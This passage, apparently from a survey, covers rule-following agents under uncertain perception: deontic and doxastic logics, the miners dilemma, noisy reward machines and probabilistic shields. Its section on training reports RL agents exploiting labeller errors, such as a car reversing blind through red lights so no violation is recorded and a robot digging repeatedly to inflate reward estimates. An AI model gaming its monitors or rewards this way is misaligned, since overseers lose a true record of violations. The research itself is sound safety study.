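$$\Rightarrow_O \neg \textit{enter}, \qquad \textit{public} \rightsquigarrow_O \textit{enter}.$$

Now the robot stays out whenever a label is missing, even at foggy gates to public footpaths, and the dangerous error is labelling private land "public". Another repair keeps the original wording but has the detector report "unknown" as a separate value, so that the supervisor can treat an unknown trigger as true and an unknown exception as false. This repair also keeps the robot out at foggy gates about as often.

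Recording "unknown" does not by itself make a system cautious. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) designed a monitor that looks for norm violations when it can observe only some of the agents' actions. It lists the facts known to be true and those known to be false, and treats the rest as unknown. In their example, three robots serve six offices, and no robot may move into an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In one step, robot 1 leaves office *a* in front of a camera, while robots 2 and 3 both move into *a* along unwatched corridors. Both have broken the norm, since robot 1 was in *a* when the step began. The monitor cannot determine where they went and detects no violation, because the system treats everything as permitted by default and the monitor reports only what it can establish.

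To remedy this, Criado and Such reconstruct the missing actions. In the next step, a camera sees robot 3 leave *a*. Robot 3 had started in office *e*, so it must have moved from *e* to *a* unseen, and the monitor can now identify the violation. In their experiments, reconstruction significantly increased the number of violations detected.

The delivery robot could reason in a similar way about lasting facts. If it passed a "private drive" sign at the road, it can infer that the garden behind the next hedge is private too. But a supervisor has to decide before the robot moves, so it can't wait for the next camera image as a monitor can. Criado and Such also assume that only the agents' own actions change anything, so their approach would not help when a gardener falls off a ladder.

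### A duty to help

So far the robot can always comply by staying out. Suppose the operator now adds a duty to go to the injured,

$$\textit{injured} \Rightarrow_O \textit{enter},$$

and ranks it above the trespass rule. The label "injured" is now the trigger of one rule and an exception to another.

If an unknown injury counts as false, the robot rolls past someone bleeding behind a hedge, and on private land the supervisor even forbids the entry that the duty requires. Counting it as true would require the robot to enter every garden it cannot see into. Making the default depend on the label's role does not help either. The supervisor would count "injured" as true for the duty and false for the exception, and since the duty outranks the prohibition, the robot would again have to enter all those gardens. Rewording the label fails for a similar reason. With "everyone is well", the robot would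 enter if the label was missing and stay out if it was wrongly applied, so the two errors would swap effects but neither would be harmless.

The duty also makes false positives more harmful, because the robot now enters the garden every time it wrongly applies the label "injured". The exception alone permitted entry but didn't require it, so the robot went in only if it had some use for the garden.

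### How often the rule fails

Suppose the detector recognises private land at 95 per cent of private gates, and reports an injury at 2 per cent of the gates where nobody is hurt. Consent comes from the operator's own list, which is always right, and the other errors are independent of each other. Where entry really is forbidden, the prohibition survives only if both labels are correct:

$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.069.$$

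The supervisor therefore permits 6.9 per cent of forbidden entries. Of this, 2 percentage points come from a false "injured" label, which always produces a strong permission, and the other 4.9 come from a missing "private" label without a false "injured" label.

Operators tend to add exceptions as they think of more emergencies, such as a fire, a gas leak or a lost child. With six exceptions, each with a 2 per cent false-positive rate, the result is

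$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.98^{6} = 0.158.$$

Now 15.8 per cent of forbidden entries are wrongly permitted, although no detector has become worse. False exceptions account for 11.4 percentage points of this, so improving the detector for "private" would no longer help much. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often occur together, as they do for the simulated car in the next section.

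The duty to help raises another problem, which is that injuries are rare. Suppose someone is injured at one gate in 1,000, and the detector recognises 90 per cent of injuries. In 100,000 approaches:

| | Labelled "injured" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Nobody injured | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 "injured" labels are correct, or about 4 per cent, even though the detector is right at 98 per cent of gates. The robot makes about 22 needless entries for each injured person it reaches.

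Entering because of the label may still be justified. It is the better choice if leaving an injured person alone is more than 22 times as bad as a needless trespass, and most people would say it is far worse than that. Without a label, the chance of an injury is about 1 in 9,800, so leaving the person alone would have to be about 9,800 times as bad. The rules cannot express either calculation, because their only values are true and false.

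For half of the "injured" labels to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. An easier option is to require agreement from a second detector with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, both detectors report an injury at 81 of the 100 gates with an injured person and at about 40 of the gates without one, so 67 per cent of the joint labels are correct, but the robot misses 19 injured people instead of 10.

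### Rules about what the agent knows

Another approach is to make the rules depend on what the agent knows. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan (2006), in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, start with the example of Uma, a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Uma has no obligation to treat Sam while she doesn't know he is ill, but she acquires one when his daughter tells her.

To make this precise, they distinguish everything that has happened from what one agent has seen of it. Uma's local history contains the events she witnessed, with a bare clock tick in place of each event she missed. She knows something if it is true in every possible course of events that would have looked the same to her. Each complete course of events has a value, and an action is good if every best continuation from the present includes it. Uma is obliged to take an action $a$ if she knows that it is good, written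 $K_u G(a)$. If treating Sam is good but Uma does not know that he is ill, she has no obligation to treat him.

This definition is too strict for the robot. Its detector sometimes reports injuries that have not happened, and the robot can never tell these false alarms from real ones. It therefore never knows that someone is injured, so it never acquires the duty.

Pacuit and colleagues also define a weaker "default" obligation, which requires only a justified belief that the action is good. An agent justifiably believes a claim if the claim is true in all the most plausible courses of events that fit what the agent has seen. New information can remove a default obligation. In their example, Uma is about to inject a patient with the better of two drugs when a nurse tells her that this patient is allergic to it. She loses the obligation to give that drug and acquires one to give the other.

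A default obligation suits fallible detectors better, but it handles rare events poorly. Since 96 per cent of "injured" labels are false, a plausibility ranking that follows these frequencies makes a false alarm the most plausible explanation for the label. The robot then has no default obligation to enter, even though a 4 per cent chance of finding an injured person could well justify entering. The ranking doesn't account for how much is at stake in the less plausible possibilities.

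If obligations depend on knowledge, an agent can also avoid them by staying ignorant. A robot with its microphone switched off would have fewer duties than one that listens. Pacuit and colleagues discuss a patient who has a heart attack in hospital. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times. They treat this obligation as a matter of setting up procedures, outside the logic itself. The robot's operator would likewise have to add a duty to look and listen at every gate. Grossi, Kooi and colleagues later developed a logic for the moment when gaining knowledge brings an obligation into force (*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, 2021).

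### Rules about what the agent believes

In October 2026 two logicians at TU Wien, one of them a co-designer of the normative supervisor, published a system in which rules can refer to beliefs directly. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, write $B\varphi$ for "the agent believes $\varphi$" and $\hat{B}\varphi$ for "the agent believes $\varphi$ is possible", meaning that it does not believe the opposite. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) Their example is a self-driving car that might move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, when there may be a cyclist on that side. With $r$ for moving right and $c$ for a cyclist, the following prohibitions differ:

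$$\mathbf{F}(r \mid Bc) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{F}(r \mid \hat{B}c).$$

If the car has no belief either way about a cyclist, only the version with $\hat{B}c$ forbids moving right.

In this notation the operator can choose a default for each predicate inside the rule itself. The trespass rule could become

$$\mathbf{F}(\textit{enter} \mid \hat{B}\,\textit{private} \wedge \neg B\,\textit{injured}),$$

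which forbids entry if the land may be private, unless the robot believes that someone is injured. Unknown triggers now count against entering, and unknown exceptions do not excuse it. For the duty to help, the operator still has to choose between $B\,\textit{injured}$ and $\hat{B}\,\textit{injured}$. The first leaves people lying behind hedges, and the second sends the robot into every garden. The logic makes the choice explicit but cannot make it.

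Engesser and Ciabattoni handle conflicts between rules by giving each rule a weight and looking for the action with the smallest total weight of violations. In the traffic example, failing to make way for the emergency vehicle costs 1, and moving right when there is a cyclist costs 2:

| | Cyclist present | No cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

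Based on the facts, the car should stay if there is a cyclist and move right if there is not. The car believes that the emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief about whether there is a cyclist. The paper scores each action by its worst outcome consistent with the car's beliefs, so staying is the best choice from the car's perspective, even if there is no cyclist.

They choose the worst case because assuming the best would be unrealistic, and averaging would be unjustified when the possibilities need not be equally likely. That is reasonable when nobody has frequencies, but the delivery robot has them, and the worst-case rule ignores them. Suppose the penalty is 10 for passing an injured person and 1 for a needless trespass. At every private gate where an injury remains possible, the worst outcome of entering is 1 and the worst outcome of passing is 10, so the robot enters. If the penalties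 are swapped, it passes every such gate. Either way, its choice is the same whether injuries occur at one gate in ten or one in a million.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the same actions are best from the agent's perspective and given the facts if the agent's beliefs are true and the rules are "local". A rule is local, roughly, if its conditions refer only to the agent's own beliefs. A MaxSAT solver, a standard type of optimisation program, can find these actions, although the two researchers have not yet implemented this. To satisfy the conditions in the traffic example, they reword the duty so that the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and does not consider a cyclist possible. On an empty road, the uncertain car now stays where it is and violates no rule.

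But the emergency vehicle is still stuck behind it. The original rule counted this as a violation, and the new one does not. A similar rewording of the trespass rule would hide false alarms. If the exception applied whenever the robot believed that someone was injured, a robot that confidently but wrongly labeled someone "injured" could enter without breaking the rule. The supervisor would record no violation, so somebody would have to count detection errors separately.

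### Does permission depend on the facts or on the evidence?

Whether the uncertain car did anything wrong depends on an old dispute in ethics. Objectivists hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including those they don't know. Perspectivists hold that it depends on their beliefs or on the evidence available to them. Kiesewetter (2011) defends the evidence version in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*. The dispute extends to what people *may* do. In *Guided by the Truth*, Whiting imagines that Franklin assures Sally he has no allergies and asks her for a peanut, which will in fact send him into anaphylactic shock. Objectivists are likely to say that she ought not to give it to him, and perspectivists are likely to say that she may. A robot that enters a private garden whose sign has fallen down is in much the same position as Sally.

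The best-known argument against objectivism concerns ten trapped miners. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody outside knows which, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, set out the outcomes:

| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | all saved | all drown |
| Block B | all drown | all saved |
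| Block neither | one drowns | one drowns |

It seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But in light of all the facts, the best action is to block the shaft the miners are in. Objectivists can't reply that the rescuers should do whatever is *probably* best in light of the facts, because everyone knows that blocking neither is not best.

Kolodny and MacFarlane add the case of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably best in light of all the facts, but the driver still ought to slow down. The delivery robot's situation after an "injured" label is similar. There is a 96 per cent chance that entry is forbidden, so a supervisor that followed the most probable verdict would keep the robot out. That could be the wrong decision, because it doesn't take into account how bad each mistake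 would be.

The miners case also raises a problem about how rules apply. The rescuers would accept that they ought to block shaft A if the miners are in A, and shaft B if the miners are in B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the obvious answer that they should block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is not generally valid for conditionals of this kind. A supervisor uses modus ponens whenever it applies a rule to a label, and Engesser and Ciabattoni make it an axiom of their logic. A rescue robot given the two conditionals would therefore have a duty to block one of the shafts.

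The best objectivist reply separates the rule from the method of deciding. Graham (2021), in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, compares morality with self-interest. Someone who believes that a good life consists in pleasure holds a theory that doesn't refer to evidence, but they can still use it under uncertainty by applying it to each possible outcome and weighing the results with a decision theory. Graham sees no reason why an objective moral theory couldn't work in the same way. On this view, people who follow the method will sometimes do wrong without being to blame. In Graham's example, Chen flips a light switch to help a friend look for a wallet. Chen has no way of knowing that someone has wired the switch to a bomb, and flipping it kills twenty people.

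Some perspectivists are not satisfied, because they think a norm itself has to guide action. Fox argues in a 2019 essay that if objectivism is true, a normative theory can never correctly guide anyone. Whiting takes no side between the two views but doubts arguments of this type. If a patient's symptoms are conclusive evidence that he needs a drug, someone who gives it to him because of the symptoms seems to act permissibly, even though his need justifies giving it. A label is likewise evidence of the injury named in the rule, but it is far from conclusive.

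Perspectivism has most trouble with advice. Suppose a rescuer concludes that she ought to block neither shaft, and someone who knows where the miners are tells her, "No, you ought to block A." The adviser is surely right. But if "ought" refers to the rescuer's own evidence, her conclusion was correct and the adviser's correction is false. The perspectivist can reply that advice changes the rescuer's evidence, which supports blocking A once she has heard it. Kiesewetter accordingly bases his defence on the role of time in judgements about what someone ought to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this makes the rescuer and the adviser talk about different bodies of evidence when they seem to disagree. The reply also fails if the rescuer distrusts the adviser, since her evidence may then still not support blocking A.

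Kolodny and MacFarlane argue against reconciling the two sides by giving "ought" an objective and a subjective sense, because two senses are too few. They imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more than the rescuer about how the water will flow. This adviser's "ought" fits neither all the facts nor the rescuer's evidence, so it would need a third sense, and further cases would need more. Graham objects that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, not two.

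Graham's division of labour is useful to the supervisor because a rule stated in terms of facts defines what counts as an error. Without such a rule, there would be no 6.9 per cent figure to reduce. A separate decision procedure can then weigh the evidence at the gate, which is all the robot has to go on. Perspectivists could agree with Graham about what the robot should do there, but would disagree afterwards about whether a robot that acted well on misleading evidence had broken the rule.

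In American law, the basic test for trespass depends on the facts, but some exceptions depend on the evidence a person had. According to The ALI Adviser's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land*, from the American Law Institute, someone who intentionally walks across another person's land is liable even if they didn't know it belonged to someone else. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Necessity* lists the conditions for entering another's property to prevent an imminent disaster to the community. The person must have "actually and reasonably believed" that action was needed, and the action itself must have been reasonable.

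The constitutional rule for police is similar. In *Case v. Montana*, in January 2026, the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that police may enter a home without a warrant when they have an "objectively reasonable basis" for thinking that someone there is badly hurt or about to be. It rejected a test resembling the weaker standard for street stops, but also declined to require probable cause. The Court held unanimously that the officers had met the standard (SCOTUSblog, *Case v. Montana*).

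If an operator wrote the robot's rule on this model, a missing "private" label would not be a defence, but a false "injured" label might be. The operator would have to decide how much evidence makes a belief in an injury reasonable, and the legal standards quoted here contain no percentage. A single label that is correct 4 per cent of the time seems a poor basis for believing that someone is injured, although it may be a good reason to stop at the gate and call out. A belief based on two independent detectors that agree, and are correct 67 per cent of the time when they do, would be much easier to defend.

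## A simulated car at a red light: repeated guesses and a learner that exploits them

The delivery robot gained from a second detector because the two detectors made their errors independently. Running one detector twice on the same garden would help much less, since whatever caused an error the first time is probably still there. Li and colleagues tested what happens when an agent treats such repeated guesses as independent evidence, and when it can also learn which guesses bring it reward. In one of their tests, a simulated car must drive through a junction, pick up a package and return home without running a red light.

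### An automaton that keeps the record

The reward for coming home depends on what the car did earlier, so its current position is not enough to determine it. A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite automaton like those behind the normative restraining bolts in the Pac-Man experiments, and it sets the reward. If the automaton is in state $u_t$ and the labelling function returns the set of propositions $\sigma_t$ for the latest move, then

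$$u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t),$$

where $\delta_u$ gives the next state and $\delta_r$ the reward.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had used the car task two years earlier. Its automaton reads three labels. "Package" and "home" mean the car has reached those places, and "ran red" means it is in the junction while the light is red.

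| State of the automaton | After "package" | After "ran red" | After "home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No package, no violation | reward 1, now "package, no violation" | now "no package, violation" | no change |
| No package, violation | reward 1, now "package, violation" | no change | no change |
| Package, no violation | no change | now "package, violation" | reward 1, end |
| Package, violation | no change | no change | reward −1, end |

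A wrong label affects the rest of the journey because each state of the automaton depends on the one before. If "ran red" is missing on the way out, the automaton stays in the "no violation" states and predicts a reward of 1 at home, where the true reward is −1. No later label corrects this, since "ran red" describes only the latest move. A false "ran red" lasts just as long. Once the automaton has recorded a violation, further violations carry no added penalty, so a car that relied on the automaton would have no reason to stop at the next red light.

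### Three ways to use an unreliable labeller

Li and colleagues give the agent an "abstraction model" in place of the true labelling function. This model could be a neural network, a sensor or a rule of thumb. During training, the agent also receives the true reward, which the simulator computes from the true labels.

They prove that acting without the true labels is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state is the pair $(s, u)$, the state of the world and the state of the automaton. In principle, Bayes' rule would give the correct belief over these pairs, but it requires the probabilities of transitions and observations, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. They also prove that the choice of abstraction model does not affect the best possible behaviour, because the model only processes a history that the agent already has. In practice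 the choice matters a great deal, because it affects what the agent learns.

They compare three ways of estimating the automaton's state. The simplest, Naive, accepts the model's best guess, using a cut-off of 0.5. One dig in the pyrite cell from the first section is therefore enough for the automaton to record gold as a certainty.

Independent Belief Updating keeps a probability for every state of the automaton instead. If $\tilde{u}_t(u)$ is the probability of state $u$ and $M(h_t)[\sigma]$ is the probability that the model gives to the set of labels $\sigma$ after history $h_t$, the update is

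$$\tilde{u}_t(u) = \sum_{\sigma,\, u'} \mathbb{1}[\delta_u(u', \sigma) = u]\; \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u')\; M(h_t)[\sigma].$$

The sum covers every pair of an earlier state and a set of labels that would lead to $u$, and each term multiplies their probabilities. Multiplying them is correct only if the latest guess is independent of the earlier ones.

Temporal Dependency Modelling bypasses the individual labels. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of its earlier inputs, learns to predict the automaton's state from the whole history. Somebody has to provide training histories paired with the automaton's true state.

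The gold-mining robot shows what goes wrong with independent updating. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell to which it gives a 0.3 chance of gold. Each dig adds 0.3 of whatever doubt remains, so after $k$ digs the belief that it has found gold is

$$b_k = b_{k-1} + 0.3\,(1 - b_{k-1}) = 1 - 0.7^k.$$

| Digs in the same cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief under independent updating | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
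| Correct belief | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every dig in a cell yields the same metal, so the robot has learned nothing since the first dig and the correct belief stays the same. The formula would be right if the robot had dug in different cells, each with an independent 0.3 chance. On a small grid, a programmer can solve the problem by updating the belief only at the first dig in each cell, as Li and colleagues do in the gold-mining version of the history-based method. This is much harder with camera images, because no two are identical and the program would have to identify which ones share the same error.

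Independent updating also cannot correct an earlier belief. Suppose the car reverses through the junction with a 0.36 chance that the light is red, and then sees something that proves the light was green. The correct probability of a violation is now zero, but independent updating keeps its estimate at 0.36 or higher because the automaton has no transition from "violation" back to "no violation". Li and colleagues use a small example of this kind to prove that independent updating can fail when part of the state is hidden, even with the best possible labeller. A good enough model makes all three methods correct when the state is fully visible, but only the history-based method has this guarantee when it is not.

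### The car that reverses and the cleaner that stays outside

Li and colleagues ran experiments on four tasks, including gold mining and the junction. In gold mining, there is a penalty of 0.02 for each movement but none for digging. At the junction, the light stays green or red for random lengths of time and turns yellow for one step before each red. The car has a forward-facing camera and can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn.

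In the kitchen task, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. The robot loses 0.05 of reward for opening the door and for each chore it does, and gains 1 for leaving a clean kitchen. In the colour-matching task, a robot car receives the name of one of 18 colours and has to touch the pillar of that colour and then enter a portal.

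For every task except gold mining, they recorded 2,000 episodes of an agent acting at random. That came to 103,000 steps at the junction, 397,000 in the kitchen and 3.7 million in colour matching. They added the true labels and the automaton's true states to these records, then trained neural networks on them to serve as abstraction models. They kept separate sets of 100 episodes for validation and testing.

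To check that the labels were unreliable, they measured a classifier's precision (the share of its labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true facts that it labels). They published the scores as a chart, without exact numbers, and concluded that the labels most important for the agent's decisions were uncertain, including "ran red" and whether a chore was done. More data would not have removed this uncertainty. At the junction and in the kitchen, the networks kept learning from the agent's experience throughout training, but they could not determine the colour of a light when the camera was facing away from it.

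They then trained the agents and averaged the results of eight runs. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" agent that received the true labels, and an agent that had a memory but made no use of the automaton. The history-based method learned about as fast as the oracle and performed about as well on all four tasks, while the memory-only agent made little progress on any of them. The results of the other two methods depended on the task:

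| Task | Best guess | Independent updating | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in a nearby pyrite cell and goes straight to the depot | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs in several different cells |
| Junction | reverses through, even at a red light | faces the light and waits for green | faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside and fails to do the chores | enters and does the chores |

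When the car reverses into the junction, it cannot see the light. In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues put the long-run chance of red at 0.36. The best-guess method rounds this down to "no violation", so the automaton never records one, and the car gets through sooner than if it had waited for green. Independent updating keeps the 0.36 as the probability that the car broke the rule, and the agent learns to wait. The assumption of independence causes little error here, since the colour of the light at one crossing barely predicts its colour at another much later.

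In the kitchen task, independent updating repeats the gold-mining error. At every step outside the kitchen, the agent counts the one-in-three chance as new, so after $t$ steps it gives each chore a probability of $1 - (2/3)^t$ of being done. After ten steps, it gives a probability of about 95 per cent that all three are done, although the true chance is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. The agent therefore has no incentive to accept the penalty for opening the door.

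The best-guess method does well in the kitchen only by luck. It rounds the one-in-three chance down to "not done", so the agent goes inside to look. The same rounding causes the violation at the junction, because there the missing label means everything is in order. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would make every blind crossing count as a violation, so the car would wait. But it would also mark every chore as done before the cleaner had seen the kitchen. Only a cut-off between 0.33 and 0.36 would work for both tasks. Probabilistic shields, which the next section describes, avoid this problem because they weigh actions by their chance of being safe.

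### Why training finds the errors

A labeller that fails only when a car reverses through a junction would score well in a test on ordinary driving, but training changes how often that situation comes up. The learner repeats actions with high estimated rewards and drops those with low ones. As it does so, errors that make bad actions look good become more frequent, while errors that make good actions look bad tend to become rare. The error rate after training can therefore be far higher than the rate measured beforehand, and many of the errors will favour the learner. In their 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues found that the simpler methods tended to exploit errors in their own models in this way.

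In the gold-mining example, the robot estimates future reward by summing over the automaton's states, weighted by its belief in each. As its belief in having gold rises from 0.3 to 0.97, so does the estimated value of going to the depot. The robot is penalized for moving to another cell but not for digging, so it can raise the estimate without penalty by digging repeatedly in the same cell, even though this doesn't change the chance that it actually has gold.

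The agents in these experiments had the advantage of receiving the true reward throughout training. A car that ran a red light lost 1 point on returning home instead of gaining 1. A car that makes one blind crossing earns an average reward of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for returning, compared with 1 for a car that waits for green. Surprisingly, the best-guess car kept reversing despite this difference.

This probably happens because the penalty comes late. In the 2022 version, the policy received only the current camera view and the automaton's estimated state. On the way home, these inputs were the same whether the car had run the light or waited, since the estimated state was "no violation" in both cases. The learner could only average the two outcomes, so the penalty made all journeys home look slightly worse and did little to discourage reversing. The agents in the 2024 study also had a memory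 of past observations, but the best-guess car still reversed.

The problem would be worse if the penalty depended on the unreliable labels. This could happen if a designer trained an agent with penalties from a normative supervisor, as Neufeld did with Pac-Man, but replaced the exact labels with labels from a camera and a cut-off. The supervisor would record no violation when the car reversed, so training would not penalize the car for running the light.

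Training does not always lead the agent towards errors. In the colour-matching task, the labels are least certain when the car is at about the distance that counts as touching a pillar. Agents learned to perform well with all three methods, and Li and colleagues think this is because an agent can drive closer to a pillar to remove the doubt. Only the history-based method estimated the automaton's state accurately on recorded journeys by a randomly acting agent. The trained agents did not need that accuracy because they could easily get a clear label, which also helped them earn the reward. The cleaner could have resolved its doubts too, by opening the kitchen door at a penalty of 0.05, but its inflated belief made even that seem unnecessary.

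### GPT-4o as a labeller

The history-based method performs best but is the hardest to reuse. A classifier for "ran red" works with any rule about red lights, while a network that predicts the state of one automaton works only with that automaton. If the operator changes the rule, somebody has to collect new examples and retrain the network. This loses part of the advantage that Neufeld and colleagues gained by separating the rules from the labels. Li and colleagues add that some real tasks may not provide enough data, because certain transitions, such as serious violations, might occur very rarely.

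They also tried a labeller that needs no training for the task. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, pictures of the junction task and asked for the colour of the cell containing a red triangle, which stood for the car. They then used its answers as labels for the best-guess and independent-updating methods on the 100 test journeys. GPT-4o was nearly as effective as the network trained on true labels, and much better than a network with random weights.

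The question was easy because it only required naming a colour in a simple drawing. The picture showed the light's colour only when the car entered the junction forwards, so GPT-4o had no more information about a blind crossing than any other labeller. The journeys also came from an agent acting at random. Li and colleagues did not train an agent on GPT-4o's labels, so the experiment does not show whether a learner would have found situations where those labels were wrong.

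### Learning the automaton from noisy labels

In these experiments, people wrote the automaton and gave it to the agent. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, a method for cases where nobody has written one. The agent has to work out from unreliable labels which sequence of events leads to success. In the simplest task, it must fetch coffee and take it to the office on a floor of 12 by 9 cells, while avoiding the decorations.

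The agent has one sensor for each kind of event and uses Bayes' rule to turn a reading into a probability. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, so when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is there is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2/108}{0.99 \times 2/108 + 0.01 \times 106/108} \approx 0.65.$$

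This is a milder form of the problem that the delivery robot had with rare injuries.

Prob-IRM generates several possible versions of each recorded episode, including each event at random according to its probability. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for an automaton. Every example has a penalty, and ILASP minimises the length of the automaton's description plus the penalties of the examples the automaton fails to explain. It can therefore treat an odd episode as a sensor error when explaining it would take too many extra rules. The agent trains with the resulting automaton, and Prob-IRM learns a new one when the current one predicts episode outcomes too poorly.

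Parać and colleagues tested noisy labels that were correct 90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time. When only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, the agents often did as well as agents with a handwritten automaton, except in some of the noisiest settings of the harder tasks. When every sensor was noisy, learning became unreliable or very slow once accuracy fell below about 75 per cent, and at 50 per cent the experiments did not finish within 24 hours.

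In October 2026, Parac, Nodari and colleagues published an extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. They replaced the earlier agents' lookup tables with neural networks and added a task with continuous movement, in which the agent has to touch coloured balls in a given order. They tested sensor accuracies of 100, 90 and 80 per cent, again mostly adding noise only to the first sensor. Prob-IRM solved every task at every accuracy level, except that its average performance on the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, fell at 80 per cent because of one especially difficult set of maps. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it.

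With 80 per cent accuracy, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, less well with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode with no wrong labels falls exponentially as the task gets longer. The same problem would arise with a rule that depends on a long series of events.

They also replaced the simulated sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task, which is closer to how a real system would get its labels. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.94 for coffee and 0.72 for the office, but only 0.59 for the decorations, the one thing the agent must avoid. Agents with a learned automaton did slightly worse than agents with a handwritten one, and neither group reached full performance.

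Prob-IRM uses independent updating and has the same main error. In an example from the 2026 paper, the agent reaches a cell where the sensor reports coffee, then walks into the wall twice, which leaves it in the same cell. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues write that this had minimal practical effect in their experiments, but one of their results shows that accumulating belief can do harm. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with the handwritten automaton did worse than those with a learned one. The small chance of a false "coffee" and a false "office" added up over many steps until the software could register the task as finished and end the episode too soon. The learned automaton happened to accumulate this belief more slowly.

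The history-based method of Li and colleagues would avoid the accumulation, but training it requires the automaton's true states, which are unavailable if the automaton itself is unknown. Prob-IRM assumes only that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a human supervisor has judged the result.

Learning a rule from examples also brings risks that a handwritten rule does not. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, Prob-IRM can learn an automaton that leaves out the coffee, since "reach the office" explains every success equally well. It can also mistake rare events for noise, because ILASP gives low penalties to examples that seldom occur. Parac and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to underrepresented outcomes and by generating extra examples from the previous automaton. These examples can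 preserve a rare path that an earlier automaton contained, but they can't supply one that it never learned. A rule learned this way could easily omit an emergency exception that applies at one gate in a thousand.

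## Fire detectors that report probabilities: weighing actions by the chance that they are safe

The car at the junction ran into trouble when a cut-off turned an uncertain reading into true or false. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) removes the cut-off. Its agents play simple games in which they must avoid fires, ghosts or grass. Neural networks estimate, for example, a 60 per cent chance of fire in the next cell, and a logic program uses such estimates to calculate the chance that each action is safe. The agent then becomes less likely to take dangerous actions.

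A shield is a component that filters an agent's actions while the agent runs. Most earlier shields, like the normative supervisor, either accept or reject an action, so they need a list of true facts. Here the labelling function instead returns a probability for each proposition, as it does in the formal model of Parac and colleagues.

### From readings to actions

Yang and colleagues write their shields in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In their driving example, the car's policy accelerates with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.2, and turns left, brakes or does nothing with probability 0.1 each. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs a 0.8 probability of an obstacle in front, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Facts that get their probabilities from a neural network are called neural predicates.

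Under one of the program's rules, accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9. Under another, an action is safe if no crash occurs. The chance that accelerating is safe is therefore

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28.$$

The shield multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of being safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^{+}(a|s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{P_{\pi}(\text{safe}|s)}, \qquad P_{\pi}(\text{safe}|s) = \sum_{a} P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\pi(a|s).$$

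Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the original policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^{+}(a|s)$ is the probability after shielding. The denominator is the average safety of the original policy. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and the others less likely.

To complete the example, suppose that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking or doing nothing never does:

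| Action | Original probability | Chance of being safe | Probability after shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The chance of a safe step rises from 52 to 68 per cent, but accelerating is still the most likely action because the original policy gave it such a high probability. A shield that rounded the readings would treat the obstacle in front as certain and rule out accelerating. The chance of a crash would then be at most 24 per cent, compared with 32 per cent under the weighted shield.

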